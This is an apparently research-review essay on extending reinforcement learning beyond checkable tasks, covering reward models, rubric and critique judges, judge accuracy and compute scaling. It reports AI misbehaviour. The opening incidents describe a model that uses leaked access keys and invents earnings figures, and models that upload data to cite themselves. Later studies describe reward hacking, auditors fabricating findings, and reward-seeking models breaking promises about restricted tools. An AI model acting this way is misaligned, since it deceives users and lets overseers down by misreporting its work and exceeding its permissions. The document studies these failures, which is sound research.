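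Another model was answering questions about companies' earnings. It searched public code for leaked access keys, found one and used it. When it still couldn't find the figures, it made them up. Some models uploaded data to temporary file-hosting services so that they could cite it as a source. (The remaining incidents include models passing messages between training runs, which has less to do with candour.)

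The last of these cases looks like reward hacking. If training gives credit for a citation without checking where the source came from, a model gets the same credit for creating a source as for finding one. The invented earnings fit the incentive account by Kalai and colleagues just as well. Both readings are guesses, because OpenAI's incident descriptions, as Constantin relates them, don't specify the rewards.

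The incidents can't show whether candour was getting better or worse, because OpenAI selected them, they come without rates, and there is no earlier set to compare them with. They do show that models can develop these habits during training, long after OpenAI had learned to train against some of them. The tests on released models are a better guide to the direction, which has changed too often for this to be an early fault that was fading: candour improved with GPT-5, became uneven with GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, improved with GPT-6 Astra and slipped with GPT-6.2.

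### Why progress has been uneven

A weak reward is the most obvious explanation for the shortfalls. Ho argues that people find it hard to say what makes writing good, so companies can't measure small improvements and build on them. In Ho's view, this is partly why reasoning helps more with mathematics than with writing. Epoch's later results fit this argument. Hong and colleagues found that the models did better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than at tasks that required judgement or learning a style from examples.

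But models also fail at real work that is easy to check. When Ho asked OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas to copy an article from one website to another, it made up the footnotes, which anyone can check against the original. Kan and colleagues ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first overall but called it bad at software engineering, the field where automatic checks are most common after mathematics.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) provides a more rigorous example. Agents were asked to invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently developed and that the models had never seen. Success was easy to measure, because a better technique produces a better-trained model. The agents ran experiments using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, and the best agent achieved 15% of the human technique's gain. A model can learn from a good check that an idea has failed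 and still be unable to think of a better one. Some of what people call a lack of judgement may therefore be a lack of originality, which a clearer reward would not necessarily fix.

Commercial priorities are a better explanation for GPT-5.2's writing, since Altman gave that explanation himself. Ho notes that the United States has about 1.7 million software engineering jobs with median pay of $133,000, compared with about 350,000 writing jobs at around $70,000. That is a wage bill of roughly $226 billion for software and $25 billion for writing, so a company that can improve only one has a strong reason to choose software. OpenAI also faced pressure from competitors. Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*, reports that it launched GPT-5.2 shortly after Altman declared a "code red" over Google's Gemini 3 Pro, though Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications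 business, said the model was not a direct result of the code red.

Priorities explain much less about professional work. OpenAI advertised GPT-6.2 as "A new standard for professional work", so it is very unlikely to have neglected the area, yet Astra's average in Epoch's test stayed at 65%. Astra's first place in the ranking by Kan and colleagues suggests that OpenAI may have improved it at other professional tasks. Or OpenAI may have lacked a reward that captured what Epoch's graders wanted.

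Tests can also make progress look slower if they drop tasks that models have learned to do, because the remaining tasks are harder. Epoch removed one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first try. Epoch now automates part of that step in its daily work. Adding a twelfth task scored at 100% to 11 tasks averaging 65% would raise the average to 68%. The Remote Labor Index avoids this problem if it keeps its original projects, and its scores have risen. Harder tasks don't explain the regression in candour, since OpenAI compared the new models with GPT-6 Astra on the same evaluations.

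More capable models are also harder to measure consistently. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, concluded this about abilities relevant to AI research in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Skills without an answer key are harder still to measure because the standard depends on who is judging. To compare GPT-4.5 with GPT-6 Astra as writers, a researcher would need to give both the same requests and have the same readers judge the responses without knowing which model wrote each one. OpenAI ran such a comparison between GPT-4o and o1-preview in 2024, and repeating it with later models would show whether the loss in personal writing has gone.

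## Can rubrics and AI judges take the place of a verifier?

To reward writing or professional judgement without an answer key, a developer needs another way to score responses. People can't grade millions of them, so the grader has to be another model. It may be a reward model trained on human preferences, an AI judge that writes a critique before comparing two answers, or an AI judge that works through a rubric. Any of these can replace the verifier in algorithms such as GRPO with few other changes. But the trained model learns whatever the grader rewards, which may not be what people want.

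### How each grader arrives at a score

A reward model learns from pairs of responses to the same request, each marked with the one that a person preferred. It gives each response a number s, and training adjusts the numbers so that this formula predicts people's choices as well as possible:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(s_B − s_A))

This is the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians have used since 1952 to turn paired comparisons into rankings. If response A scores 2 and response B scores 1, it predicts that people will prefer A 73% of the time. The finished reward model can score a single response quickly but gives no reasons. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) warns that these models tend to overfit superficial features such as length and formatting.

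A critique judge gives reasons before scores. In *Writing-Zero*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025) at Alibaba built one for creative writing, mostly in Chinese. It reads a request and two responses, writes principles that suit the request, criticises both responses using those principles, and then scores each from 0 to 10.

To make the judge, they took 1,000 pairs of texts with known human preferences and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write critiques of each pair in both orders. Claude favoured whichever text came first about 60% of the time, so they kept only the 500 pairs on which its choice matched the human preference in both orders. They trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to imitate these critiques, then trained it further with reinforcement learning, using a reward of 1 for scoring the preferred text higher and −1 for scoring it lower. The judge was therefore itself trained with RLVR,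 with human preferences as the correct answers.

Jia and colleagues used the judge to train a writing model. The model wrote a group of responses to each request, and they picked one at random as a temporary reference. Each response received a reward of 1 if the judge scored it above the reference and −1 if not. They discarded groups in which nearly all the rewards were the same. Because the reference comes from the current model, the standard rises as the model improves.

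With a rubric, the simplest method is for a judge to decide whether the response meets each criterion. The reward is then the weight of the criteria it meets divided by the total weight:

reward = Σ wⱼ · cⱼ / Σ wⱼ

Here wⱼ is the weight of criterion j, and cⱼ is 1 if the response meets it and 0 if not. Gunjal and colleagues point out that an ordinary verifier is the special case where the only criterion is that the answer matches the key.

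### One rubric, from criteria to reward

One of their medical questions asks how much sodium bicarbonate a 65-kilogram patient with dangerously acidic blood should receive in the first four hours. The usual formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer recommends only about 150 at first because correcting the acidity too quickly can cause complications.

GPT-4o wrote a rubric from that reference answer. The table lists the rubric's criteria in shortened form, with the weights that Gunjal and colleagues assigned for training: 1.0 for essential items, 0.7 for important items, 0.3 for optional items and 0.9 for pitfalls to avoid. The two answers are invented. Answer A recommends 150 mEq and explains why, but omits some of the patient's data. Answer B calculates 780 mEq neatly and recommends giving all of it.

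| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula | 1.0 | 1 | 1 |
| Recommends about 150 mEq | 1.0 | 1 | 0 |
| Explains why the first dose is partial | 0.7 | 1 | 0 |
| Shows the calculation | 0.7 | 1 | 1 |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 0.7 | 0 | 1 |
| Interprets the patient's base deficit | 0.3 | 0 | 1 |
| Warns against overcorrection | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |
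| Reward | 5.3 in total | 4.3 / 5.3 = 0.81 | 2.7 / 5.3 = 0.51 |

Answer A gets the higher reward, but B still earns half the marks despite recommending a dose five times too large. If every answer in a GRPO group recommended that dose, training would reinforce the best-presented one.

The wording of a single item can also reverse the result. Gunjal and colleagues intended pitfall items to be worded so that a good response satisfies them, but GPT-4o worded this one as "Does not mention the risks" of overcorrection. It also gave the item a weight of −1, which suits that wording, but training uses only positive weights. A judge that read the item literally would therefore give its 0.9 points to B instead of A, and B would win by 0.68 to 0.64.

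Gunjal and colleagues got their best results when the judge read the whole rubric and gave the response one rating from 1 to 10, instead of adding up scores for each item. This lets the judge treat a dangerous dose as decisive, but a developer can no longer see which criteria produced the score.

### How much rubrics helped in medicine and science

The main experiments used GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The baseline was the same training with a judge that rated each response from 1 to 10 without a rubric. Training with rubrics beat this baseline by up to 31% on HealthBench and by 7% on the science test GPQA, both in relative terms. GPT-4o-mini also graded the HealthBench responses, so some of the larger gain may come from learning that judge's preferences. GPQA is multiple choice, so its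 smaller gain is better evidence that the model improved.

A second experiment, with 3,500 HealthBench questions for training and 1,000 others for testing, helps separate the effect of the rubric from that of the reference answer.

| Training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge's rating alone | 23.9% |
| Judge's rating, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
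| Rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Rubric that people wrote | 34.8% |

Giving the judge a reference answer helped about as much as giving it a rubric, and giving it both helped more. A good part of the benefit came from something close to an answer key. The questions are open-ended, but an expert can write down what a good answer should contain. That is much harder for a short story, since an excellent story may have nothing in common with the reference.

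The details of rubric design mattered less. Leaving out the pitfalls made no difference, and leaving out the importance labels raised the score from 37.2% to 38.8%. The full rubric, in apparently the same setup, scored 35.9% in the other experiment, so a gap of a point or two may be chance. Generic criteria applied to every question did worse than rubrics written for each one.

Rubrics can also supplement a verifier. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric methods, describes one experiment in which combining verifiable rewards for closed questions with rubric rewards for open ones worked better than using either alone. Another experiment used rubrics in mathematics to penalise faulty reasoning steps that a check on the final answer would have missed.

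### What a reward model neglects

Yin and colleagues found that a reward model improved conversation more than a verifier did. Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025), in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, asked whether a long chain of thought helps with conversation too. They trained pairs of models with the same reward model and the same set of about 7,500 real user requests, but only one model in each pair reasoned before it answered. All the models in the table started as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and learned to imitate responses from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash before reinforcement learning.

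| Model | Chat, average of three tests | Creative writing | Instruction following (IFEval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10.1 | 55.0 | 75.6 |
| After imitation, no reasoning | 18.5 | 78.5 | 70.8 |
| After imitation, with reasoning | 19.4 | 78.7 | 72.3 |
| After reinforcement learning, no reasoning | 35.8 | 83.6 | 61.2 |
| After reinforcement learning, with reasoning | 44.0 | 84.3 | 57.1 |

Most of the improvement in chat came from reinforcement learning, and reasoning added eight points. In creative writing, most of the improvement came from imitating Gemini, and reasoning made almost no difference. AI judges produced both the chat and writing scores. In a blind test, people compared a related pair of models on 50 requests and preferred the reasoning model on 31 of them (62%), which is encouraging but could be luck.

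Instruction following got worse even though a program can easily check it. Bhaskar and colleagues blame the reward model, which can't reliably detect whether a response obeyed an instruction such as "do not use commas". Their training neglected this skill, much as RLVR can neglect conversation. This supports the coverage position, because the loss depended on what the reward measured and not on whether the reward came from a verifier.

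The quality of the reward model also mattered a lot. In another set of runs, a reasoning model scored 75.1 in creative writing before reinforcement learning. Training with a strong reward model, Skywork-V2, raised the score to 80.4, while a weaker one, ArmoRM, lowered it to 63.3. Writing can therefore get worse even when a model trains on ordinary conversations with a reward meant to measure their quality.

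### How well models judge research

AI judges can help train better researchers only if they can recognise good research ideas. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested this with 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the experts' preferred proposal 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for human experts.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety scored them from 1 to 5. Pairs of researchers then discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept only pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart with strong confidence. That researcher's preference became the correct answer, and the 77% is how often other researchers' scores agreed with it. The test measures agreement with experts, who may have preferred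 a proposal that would not have produced useful results.

Before discussion, the experts themselves agreed on proposals for the same research question only 53% of the time, little better than chance. After discussion, agreement was 68% among strongly confident judgements. The 77% is also partly due to counting only pairs whose two scores were far apart, which are the easier cases.

Even the 60% may overstate what the models could do. Baig and colleagues tested 19 models, and all the others were within the range expected from guessing. If all 19 had guessed independently, the best of them would still have had a 40% to 50% chance of reaching 60% on so few pairs. (Fable 5 did improve from 48% to 60% when it reasoned for longer, which suggests some real ability.)

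A commenter on the forum post about *TASTE* objects that the people and Fable 5 both had too few resources for the task. By the commenter's estimate, people spent about ten minutes on each proposal, while Fable 5 used few tokens and could not search the web. More time, tokens and web access might raise both figures, but it's unclear whether they would narrow the gap.

### What a weak judge costs

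A judge that is often wrong can still be useful if its errors are random. Suppose a judge compares two answers and picks the better one with probability q. Count each correct choice as +1 and each wrong one as −1. The average is then

q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1

A perfect judge averages 1, a judge with 77% accuracy averages 0.54, one with 60% accuracy averages 0.2, and a coin toss averages 0.

This average is the useful signal in each comparison. The noise doesn't shrink with it, because every comparison still pushes the model by a full step in one direction or the other. Averaging n comparisons divides the noise by √n, so matching the signal-to-noise ratio of a perfect judge takes roughly

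1 / (2q − 1)²

times as many comparisons. At 77% accuracy that is 3.4 times as many, and at 60% it is 25 times. A developer who replaced the experts in *TASTE* with Fable 5 would therefore need about seven times as many comparisons. AI judgements are so much cheaper than experts' time that this could be a good bargain.

In *From Faithfulness to Correctness*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2025) improved a model's answers using a weak judge, a reward model that checks answers to everyday questions sentence by sentence. It compares each sentence with supporting documents, then reasons about whether the sentence is true, since the documents may be wrong or misleading. Its best version had an F1 score of 0.34 at finding false sentences. (F1 combines the share of false sentences that were found with the share of flagged sentences that were actually false, and a perfect score is 1.) Yet training with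 this reward model and another that scored usefulness improved the correctness of answers by up to 30.3%.

The calculation fails when errors have a pattern. For example, two judges could each be right 60% of the time for different reasons. The first recognises the better answer in a fifth of cases and guesses at random in the rest. The second always picks the longer answer, which happens to be better 60% of the time. With enough comparisons, a model trained on the first judge's choices learns to write better answers, while a model trained on the second's learns to write longer ones. Adding more data makes the second model learn to favour length more reliably.

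The covariance calculation for RLVR gives the same result. Random errors shrink the covariance between the reward and every trait by the same factor, 2q − 1, so training slows down but keeps its direction. A judge that favours length adds a covariance between reward and length, so length increases even if it is unrelated to quality. *TASTE* found systematic errors like this. Reversing the order of two proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to.

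### When a more accurate judge trained a worse writer

Accuracy alone would have been a poor way to choose between the judges in *Writing-Zero*. On two sets of Chinese writing, the critique judge agreed with human preferences on 57.5% and 54.8% of pairs. An ordinary reward model, trained on far more data, agreed on 64.7% and 62.8%. If all the errors were random, the critique judge would need about four times as many comparisons as the reward model to be equally reliable on the first set.

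Jia and colleagues used each judge to train the same pretrained Qwen model. They scored the trained models on WritingBench, a public test graded by an AI judge, and on their own test, graded by a separate reward model whose scores closely matched human ratings.

| Model | WritingBench | Own test |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 6.89 | 1.23 |
| Trained with the ordinary reward model | 8.87 | 2.83 |
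| Trained with the critique judge (Writing-Zero) | 8.29 | 3.84 |

The model trained with the ordinary reward model had the highest WritingBench score of all the models tested, including DeepSeek's R1. But early in training, some of its responses became largely unreadable gibberish. It also learned to add long explanations of how well it had met the request, which made up 22% of its average response, compared with about 4% for Writing-Zero. This reward hacking inflated its scores from both the reward model and a public benchmark. Benchmark gains are therefore weak evidence of better writing unless people have also read the responses.

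The two runs also used different training algorithms, so the critique judge may not account for all of the improvement. Jia and colleagues used human evaluators only for a second pair of models, both trained from a model that had already learned to follow instructions. The model trained with the critique judge clearly beat its starting point, with 47 wins, 13 losses and 106 ties. Against the model trained with the ordinary reward model, it had 28 wins, 18 losses and 120 ties, a difference too small to show which was better.

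Taking eight votes on each pair raised the critique judge's accuracy on the first set only slightly, from 57.5% to 59.2%. If its errors had been independent across votes, accuracy would have risen to about 66%. The judge must therefore have repeated many of its mistakes, although some of what counted as mistakes may be cases where people would disagree with each other.

### How fast a model finds a flaw in its judge

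Bhaskar and colleagues planted a bias to see how quickly models would exploit it. They gave every response containing the word "absolutely" a bonus of half a standard deviation of the reward, then counted how many responses used the word.

| Training step | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 1% |
| 40 | 3% | 15% |
| 70 | 19% | 96% |
| 100 | 95% | 96% |

Both models eventually used the word almost every time, but the reasoning model got there sooner. The bonus was only part of the reward, and the rest depended on the quality of the response.

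Bhaskar and colleagues also looked for habits that models had picked up from the reward model without any planted bonus. Reinforcement learning made responses about 170 words longer, with or without reasoning. The model without reasoning added more bullet points. The share of responses containing self-praise, such as calling the answer comprehensive, rose by 22 percentage points for the reasoning model and 11 for the other. The reasoning model also ended more often with an offer to continue the conversation. A developer can easily penalise bullet points, but detecting self-praise requires another judgement.

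### Using the gap between writing and judging

*Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) tries to make a judge harder to exploit by changing what it rewards as training proceeds. The judge is a frozen copy of the model being trained. A model that can't write a good story may not recognise one either, so the method can work only if the model is better at judging stories than at writing them.

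They call this difference the generation-verification gap and define it in terms of choosing among drafts. Let G be the average quality of one story from the model. Let V be the average quality of the story that the same model picks as its favourite from N of its own. The gap exists if, for some N,

V − G > 0

To test this, they had Qwen models write several stories for each prompt, compare every pair, and keep the one with the most wins. GPT-5.2 then judged the chosen stories better than single attempts, even when the model had chosen between only two drafts. The advantage grew with the number of drafts and was larger for an 8-billion-parameter model than for one with 4 billion. Epoch AI found that models prefer their own output to better human work, but that bias can't determine the result when the model wrote both texts.

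Motwani and colleagues then trained the 4-billion-parameter model with a fixed rubric and absolute scores, following the method of Gunjal and colleagues. The training reward rose steadily to near its maximum, but GPT-5.2's comparisons with the original model showed no consistent improvement in the stories as training went on. Some stories contained repeated phrases and stray non-English words. Because a model made these comparisons, they don't establish what human readers would have thought of the stories at each stage.

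They also trained models on one criterion at a time, such as plot coherence or character development. The stories kept improving on the chosen criterion, but their overall quality peaked after about 100 training steps and then fell. So a criterion that is a good guide to quality at first can become a bad one as training on it continues.

Their method, RcRL, adds a new criterion every 100 steps. The newest criterion carries half the weight, and the earlier ones share the other half. Instead of giving absolute scores, the judge compares every pair among the model's eight stories, and a story's reward on a criterion is the share of the other seven that it beats. If there are three criteria so far and a story wins six of its seven comparisons on the newest, three on the first and four on the second, its reward is

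½ · 6/7 + ¼ · 3/7 + ¼ · 4/7 ≈ 0.68

The following results on FictionBench, a story-writing test with GPT-5.2 as the judge, show what each part of the method contributed.

| Training | Win rate against the original model |
|---|---|
| All criteria at once, absolute scores | 57.5% |
| All criteria, with some dropped at random | 65.7% |
| All criteria at once, pairwise comparisons | 69.6% |
| Criteria added gradually, absolute scores | 55.7% |
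| Criteria added gradually, pairwise comparisons (RcRL) | 73.9% |
| RcRL with a KL penalty | 50.5% |

On this test, most of the gain came from comparing stories instead of scoring them. Gradually introducing the criteria added about four more points, but the result depended on their order. Three other orders gave win rates between 73.9% and 81.0%. A KL penalty, which keeps a model close to its starting point, prevented reward hacking but also prevented the model from learning, leaving its stories no better than the original model's.

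Motwani and colleagues also had three professional annotators each compare 500 pairs of stories from the finished RcRL model and the original model. The annotators preferred the RcRL model's stories 70.5% of the time. This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can improve a skill with no answer key, and it counts against the idea that such skills must decline. The annotators didn't compare RcRL with the fixed rubric, so the evidence that changing the criteria helps still comes from AI judges. Those judges also differed on another writing test, where GPT-5.2 preferred the new model's stories 69% of the time and Claude Opus 4.5 only 59%.

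For health advice, by contrast, pairwise comparisons hardly mattered. RcRL improved the HealthBench score by 14.6%, compared with 8.3% for the fixed rubric, but adding criteria gradually with absolute scores improved it by 13.4%. Motwani and colleagues explain that health criteria are easier to verify. A judge can decide whether an answer lists a treatment's side effects without seeing another answer, but "a clear plot structure" is hard to judge without a comparison.

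Pairwise comparison also requires more judgements than absolute scoring. Eight stories make 28 pairs, so a rubric with 13 criteria requires 364 judgements for each prompt, instead of at most 104. Motwani and colleagues suggest running tournaments to reduce the number. Their method still depends on people to write the criteria and on the model's ability to tell better work from worse. The near-chance scores on *TASTE* suggest that few models could yet judge research proposals well enough to train themselves.

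## What follows for extending reinforcement learning beyond checkable tasks?

Reinforcement learning has become a much larger part of training since the first reasoning models. In 2025, the Allen Institute still spent about five times as long on pretraining Olmo 3 as on all later training. A year later, Lambert (2026), in *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, reports that reinforcement learning on balance uses more computing power than pretraining, and that models are trained in about a million environments, each consisting of a task and a way to score attempts at it. Lambert's example is Reflection's model Beam, which had under four weeks of pretraining on 6,144 chips, then four weeks of reinforcement learning on about 10,500. Beam made more than 100 million attempts during reinforcement learning, compared with about five million for DeepSeek's R1-Zero.

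At this scale, skills that developers can't score miss most of the practice that other skills get. These skills could account for much of what people want from a model, since Motwani and colleagues cite an estimate that 56.4% of real use involves open-ended requests such as advice, explanations and creative writing.

### Forecasts based on verifiability

In July 2025 Wei proposed a "verifier's law", which holds that training an AI to do a task gets easier in proportion to how verifiable the task is, and that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. Wei expected that within a few years AI would solve the problems that have all five of the properties that make a task easy to train on. Quick and accurate checks let a network make many updates and learn a lot from each.

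Karpathy made a similar argument that November. In the passage that Willison (2025) quotes, he calls verifiability the "most predictive feature" and says that to practise a task, an AI must be able to start again, make many attempts, and have each one scored automatically. In the longer text that MarketNews reprinted, he says that ability at any other task has to come from imitation, which he considers weaker, or from "neural net magic of generalization fingers crossed".

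The evidence for these forecasts was weaker than their wording suggested. Wei notes that most proposed benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them so far, but he adds that a benchmark without easy checks would struggle to become popular, so there are few hard-to-check benchmarks for comparison. The law also applies only to solvable tasks, which makes it difficult to refute, since anyone can say that an unsolved problem has no solution. Karpathy later contrasted OpenAI's best coding model, which can reorganise a whole code base in an hour, with its free voice mode, which makes mistakes on simple questions. Willison points out that the voice mode runs on a model from the GPT-4o era, so the model's age may explain much of the gap.

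Others expect reasoning learned on checkable problems to carry over to tasks that can't be checked. DeepSeek, for example, credited R1's better open-ended answers to the general benefits of large-scale reinforcement learning. Some instead hope to make more tasks checkable. O'Reilly's *Software 2.0 Means Verifiable AI* welcomes Karpathy's emphasis on verification but warns that verification might be harder than training the models.

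Wei and Karpathy's argument implied that models' skill in mathematics and code would pull further ahead of their writing and judgement in 2026. If reasoning carried over freely, models with similar benchmark scores should also have done about equally well on work that people have to judge. If checks can be extended to more kinds of work, models should have improved at particular tasks once someone built checks for those tasks.

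The results mostly fit a mixture of the first and last predictions. In Epoch AI's November study, two models with similar benchmark results were 17 points apart on Epoch's own work, which counts against free transfer. GPT-5 was more honest about missing images and broken tools after training on tasks with a planted obstacle, as the last prediction would suggest. But the verifier's law leaves out the developer's choices, since an easy check helps only if the developer uses it to reward the right behaviour. Abstention on short factual questions is easy to score, yet OpenAI's models became more likely to guess after GPT-5.1 and stayed that way for several releases.

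### Making a task checkable

Wei points out that developers can make many tasks easier to check by doing some of the work in advance, such as writing an answer key for a competition problem or enough test cases for a coding problem. Someone first has to solve the problem or think of the ways a program might fail, but each check after that takes very little effort.

Machine-checked proof removes the need for an answer key, so even open problems can serve as training tasks. In a language such as Lean, a person or a model writes a theorem and its proof as code, and a program checks whether every step follows from the rules of logic and earlier results. A developer can reward the model with 1 if the program accepts the proof and 0 if it doesn't. The check also covers the reasoning, which an ordinary verifier ignores.

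In October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model. About 45% of them, or roughly 325, came with proof code that a computer can check using Lean, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (2026) reports that a sign error caused the withdrawals, which is the kind of mistake that Lean catches. The share of published manuscripts with proof code doesn't show how much of the model's training used proof checking as a reward.

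Lean can't check whether the code states the theorem people had in mind. For the natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on), Lean defines 3 − 5 as 0. If someone declares a, b and the result to be natural numbers and asks whether a − b can be negative, they can get a valid proof that it can't. A reward for accepted proofs would reinforce that proof as strongly as a useful one. Proof checking also doesn't measure whether a theorem is interesting or whether anyone can follow the argument. It can't be used on a legal brief or a short story, because neither has a formal statement to prove.

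Outside mathematics, developers can sometimes make a task checkable by planting the answer themselves. *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning* (Rosu and Wang, 2026) did this for auditing, in which one model questions another to uncover undesirable behaviour. Rosu and Wang trained Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 4.5 as the auditor. One reward scored how concerning its findings were. Another was a yes-or-no reward on target models whose instructions contained a hidden behaviour that Rosu and Wang wrote. Both rewards failed because the auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings or to announce conclusions it hadn't established.

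A third reward worked better. A judge compared two investigations of the same target, and half of the training used targets with nothing hidden, to keep false alarms low. The trained auditor scored 72.7 for audit quality, compared with 68.0 for Claude Opus 4.6, a more capable model. The realism score of its investigations also rose from 4.6 to 14.0, although the reward did not target realism separately. So planting the answer made the task easier to score, but Rosu and Wang still needed an AI judge.

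Steinhardt (2026), in *Foundation Models for Oversight*, plans to apply RLVR to harder questions about models, such as whether a model has an objective it wouldn't admit to. Steinhardt wants an assistant that turns such a question into a criterion an experiment can test. The assistant would first learn from a large body of experiments on the model in question, then practise by RLVR on oversight tasks with verified answers, and only then learn to answer questions in ordinary language. The last step would depend partly on transfer from the verified tasks to questions whose answers nobody has verified.

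### Paying for judgement or relying on transfer

Experts can judge almost any task, but they are far too slow to score every attempt. If an expert took ten minutes over each answer, R1-Zero's 5.3 million answers would require about 890,000 hours, or 440 people working for a year. Beam's 100 million attempts would require more than 8,000 people. Developers can instead have experts write rubrics or test an AI judge, which then scores the attempts.

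An AI judge mainly requires computing power. Random mistakes increase the amount needed without changing what the model learns, but consistent mistakes cause it to learn the wrong thing. Skills remain uncovered if the judge can't recognise better work in them. Research planning may be one such skill, since all but one of the models in *TASTE* did no better than chance at choosing between proposals.

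Relying on transfer requires no new reward, so it is the easiest option, but developers can't choose what it will improve. In experiments by Yin and colleagues, training on mathematics preserved a small model's conversational skill but did little to improve it.

Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, used reinforcement learning on realistic scenarios to reward beneficial traits. The model improved on dozens of benchmarks of aligned and beneficial behaviour, including some outside the fields it had trained on, and the gains persisted under adversarial pressure. A developer may therefore not need a separate reward for honesty in medicine, education and programming. But the training rewarded beneficial traits directly, so there is little reason to expect that training on mathematics problems alone would produce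 those traits.

### How gains grow with computing power

On checkable tasks, developers can predict fairly well what more training will achieve. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (an hour's use of one chip) to study how scores rise during training. They fitted an S-shaped curve:

score = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

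R₀ is the score before training, C is the computing power used so far, and A is the ceiling that the score approaches. C_mid is the computing power needed to achieve half of the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. Suppose a model starts at 20%, its ceiling is 60%, C_mid is 1,000 GPU-hours and B is 1. It reaches 40% after 1,000 GPU-hours, 50% after 3,000 and 56% after 9,000, so the second tripling adds less than the first.

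Khatri and colleagues used the early part of a training run to predict performance in the rest of the run, up to 100,000 GPU-hours. They found that training methods differ in the maximum performance they can reach, while many details mainly affect how quickly a model approaches that maximum. Developers can therefore compare methods in short runs before starting a long one. The predictions cover performance on problems similar to those in training, so they don't show what happens to writing or abstention.

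Open-ended rewards have nothing as reliable. The closest equivalent is the training curve for RcRL, a method from Motwani and colleagues that gradually adds criteria to a rubric. Averaged over five runs, the model's win rate against its original version reached about 75% by step 1,300. With a fixed rubric, it levelled off early at about 55% to 65%. Motwani and colleagues say that standard self-improvement methods stall or collapse within 50 to 250 steps, so RcRL considerably extends how long training can continue before that happens.

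Their curve measures progress in training steps, but later steps take more computing power because each new criterion adds comparisons. If the method continues to 13 criteria, the second half of the 1,300 steps accounts for 73% of the comparisons. The later gains would look slower if plotted against computing power. The win rate also depends on the judgments of another model, GPT-5.2, whereas a mathematics score counts right answers.

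Researchers do have scaling laws for learned rewards, but the curves have a different shape. Gao and colleagues (2023), cited by Motwani and colleagues, found that the learned reward keeps rising with further optimisation while true quality gets worse. When a verifier is nearly always right, training after the curve flattens mostly wastes money, but further training with a flawed judge can undo earlier progress, so the developer also has to know when to stop.

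### Models that learn to follow the grader

Adding graders for more tasks could also unintentionally teach a model to work out what the grader rewards and do that, whatever the user or developer intended. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, call this reward-seeking. It differs from reward hacking, because a model can cheat out of narrow habit, such as always skipping difficult tests, without representing the grader. A reward-seeking model can also behave well as long as it expects the grader to reward good behaviour.

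Ordinary tests can't detect reward-seeking, because when the grader rewards what the developer wants, a reward-seeking model and one that follows the developer's intentions give identical answers. Describing a conflict between the grader and the developer in the prompt doesn't solve this, since a capable model may treat the prompt as a test and give the answer the tester seems to want.

Højmark and colleagues changed what two copies of a model believed by training them on invented documents, such as news articles, memos and style guides. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred list comprehensions (a compact way to build a list in Python code) and users preferred for-loops, which are longer. In the other copy's documents, these preferences were reversed. Each copy read about 9,200 documents, with equal amounts of text about the grader and the users. The documents described only what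 the grader and users wanted, never how AI models behaved, so that the copies couldn't simply imitate an example.

Both copies then did the same programming tasks. The measure was

gap = rate of comprehensions when the grader wants them − rate when the grader wants loops

If the first copy used comprehensions in 80% of its programs and the second in 30%, the gap would be 50 percentage points in the grader's favour.

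The opposing party is essential to the design. In earlier experiments with only one party, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required comprehensions. It concluded that the leadership must want to obey the law, and started using comprehensions. With the two parties in direct conflict, the model can't satisfy both.

To check that the method worked, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, each version sided with the party it had learned to please. A version that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to reward-hack had a gap of 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

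They then tested versions of o3 saved at different stages of one reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. Across 14 sets of programming tasks, later versions sided more with the grader against users or leadership. When the conflict was between two other parties, such as users and leadership, the gap between them changed comparatively little. If later versions had simply become better at applying what the documents said, all the gaps should have widened, so this explanation doesn't fit well.

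Another experiment examined honesty instead of programming style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed to finish the task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Believed the grader rewards finishing | Believed the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

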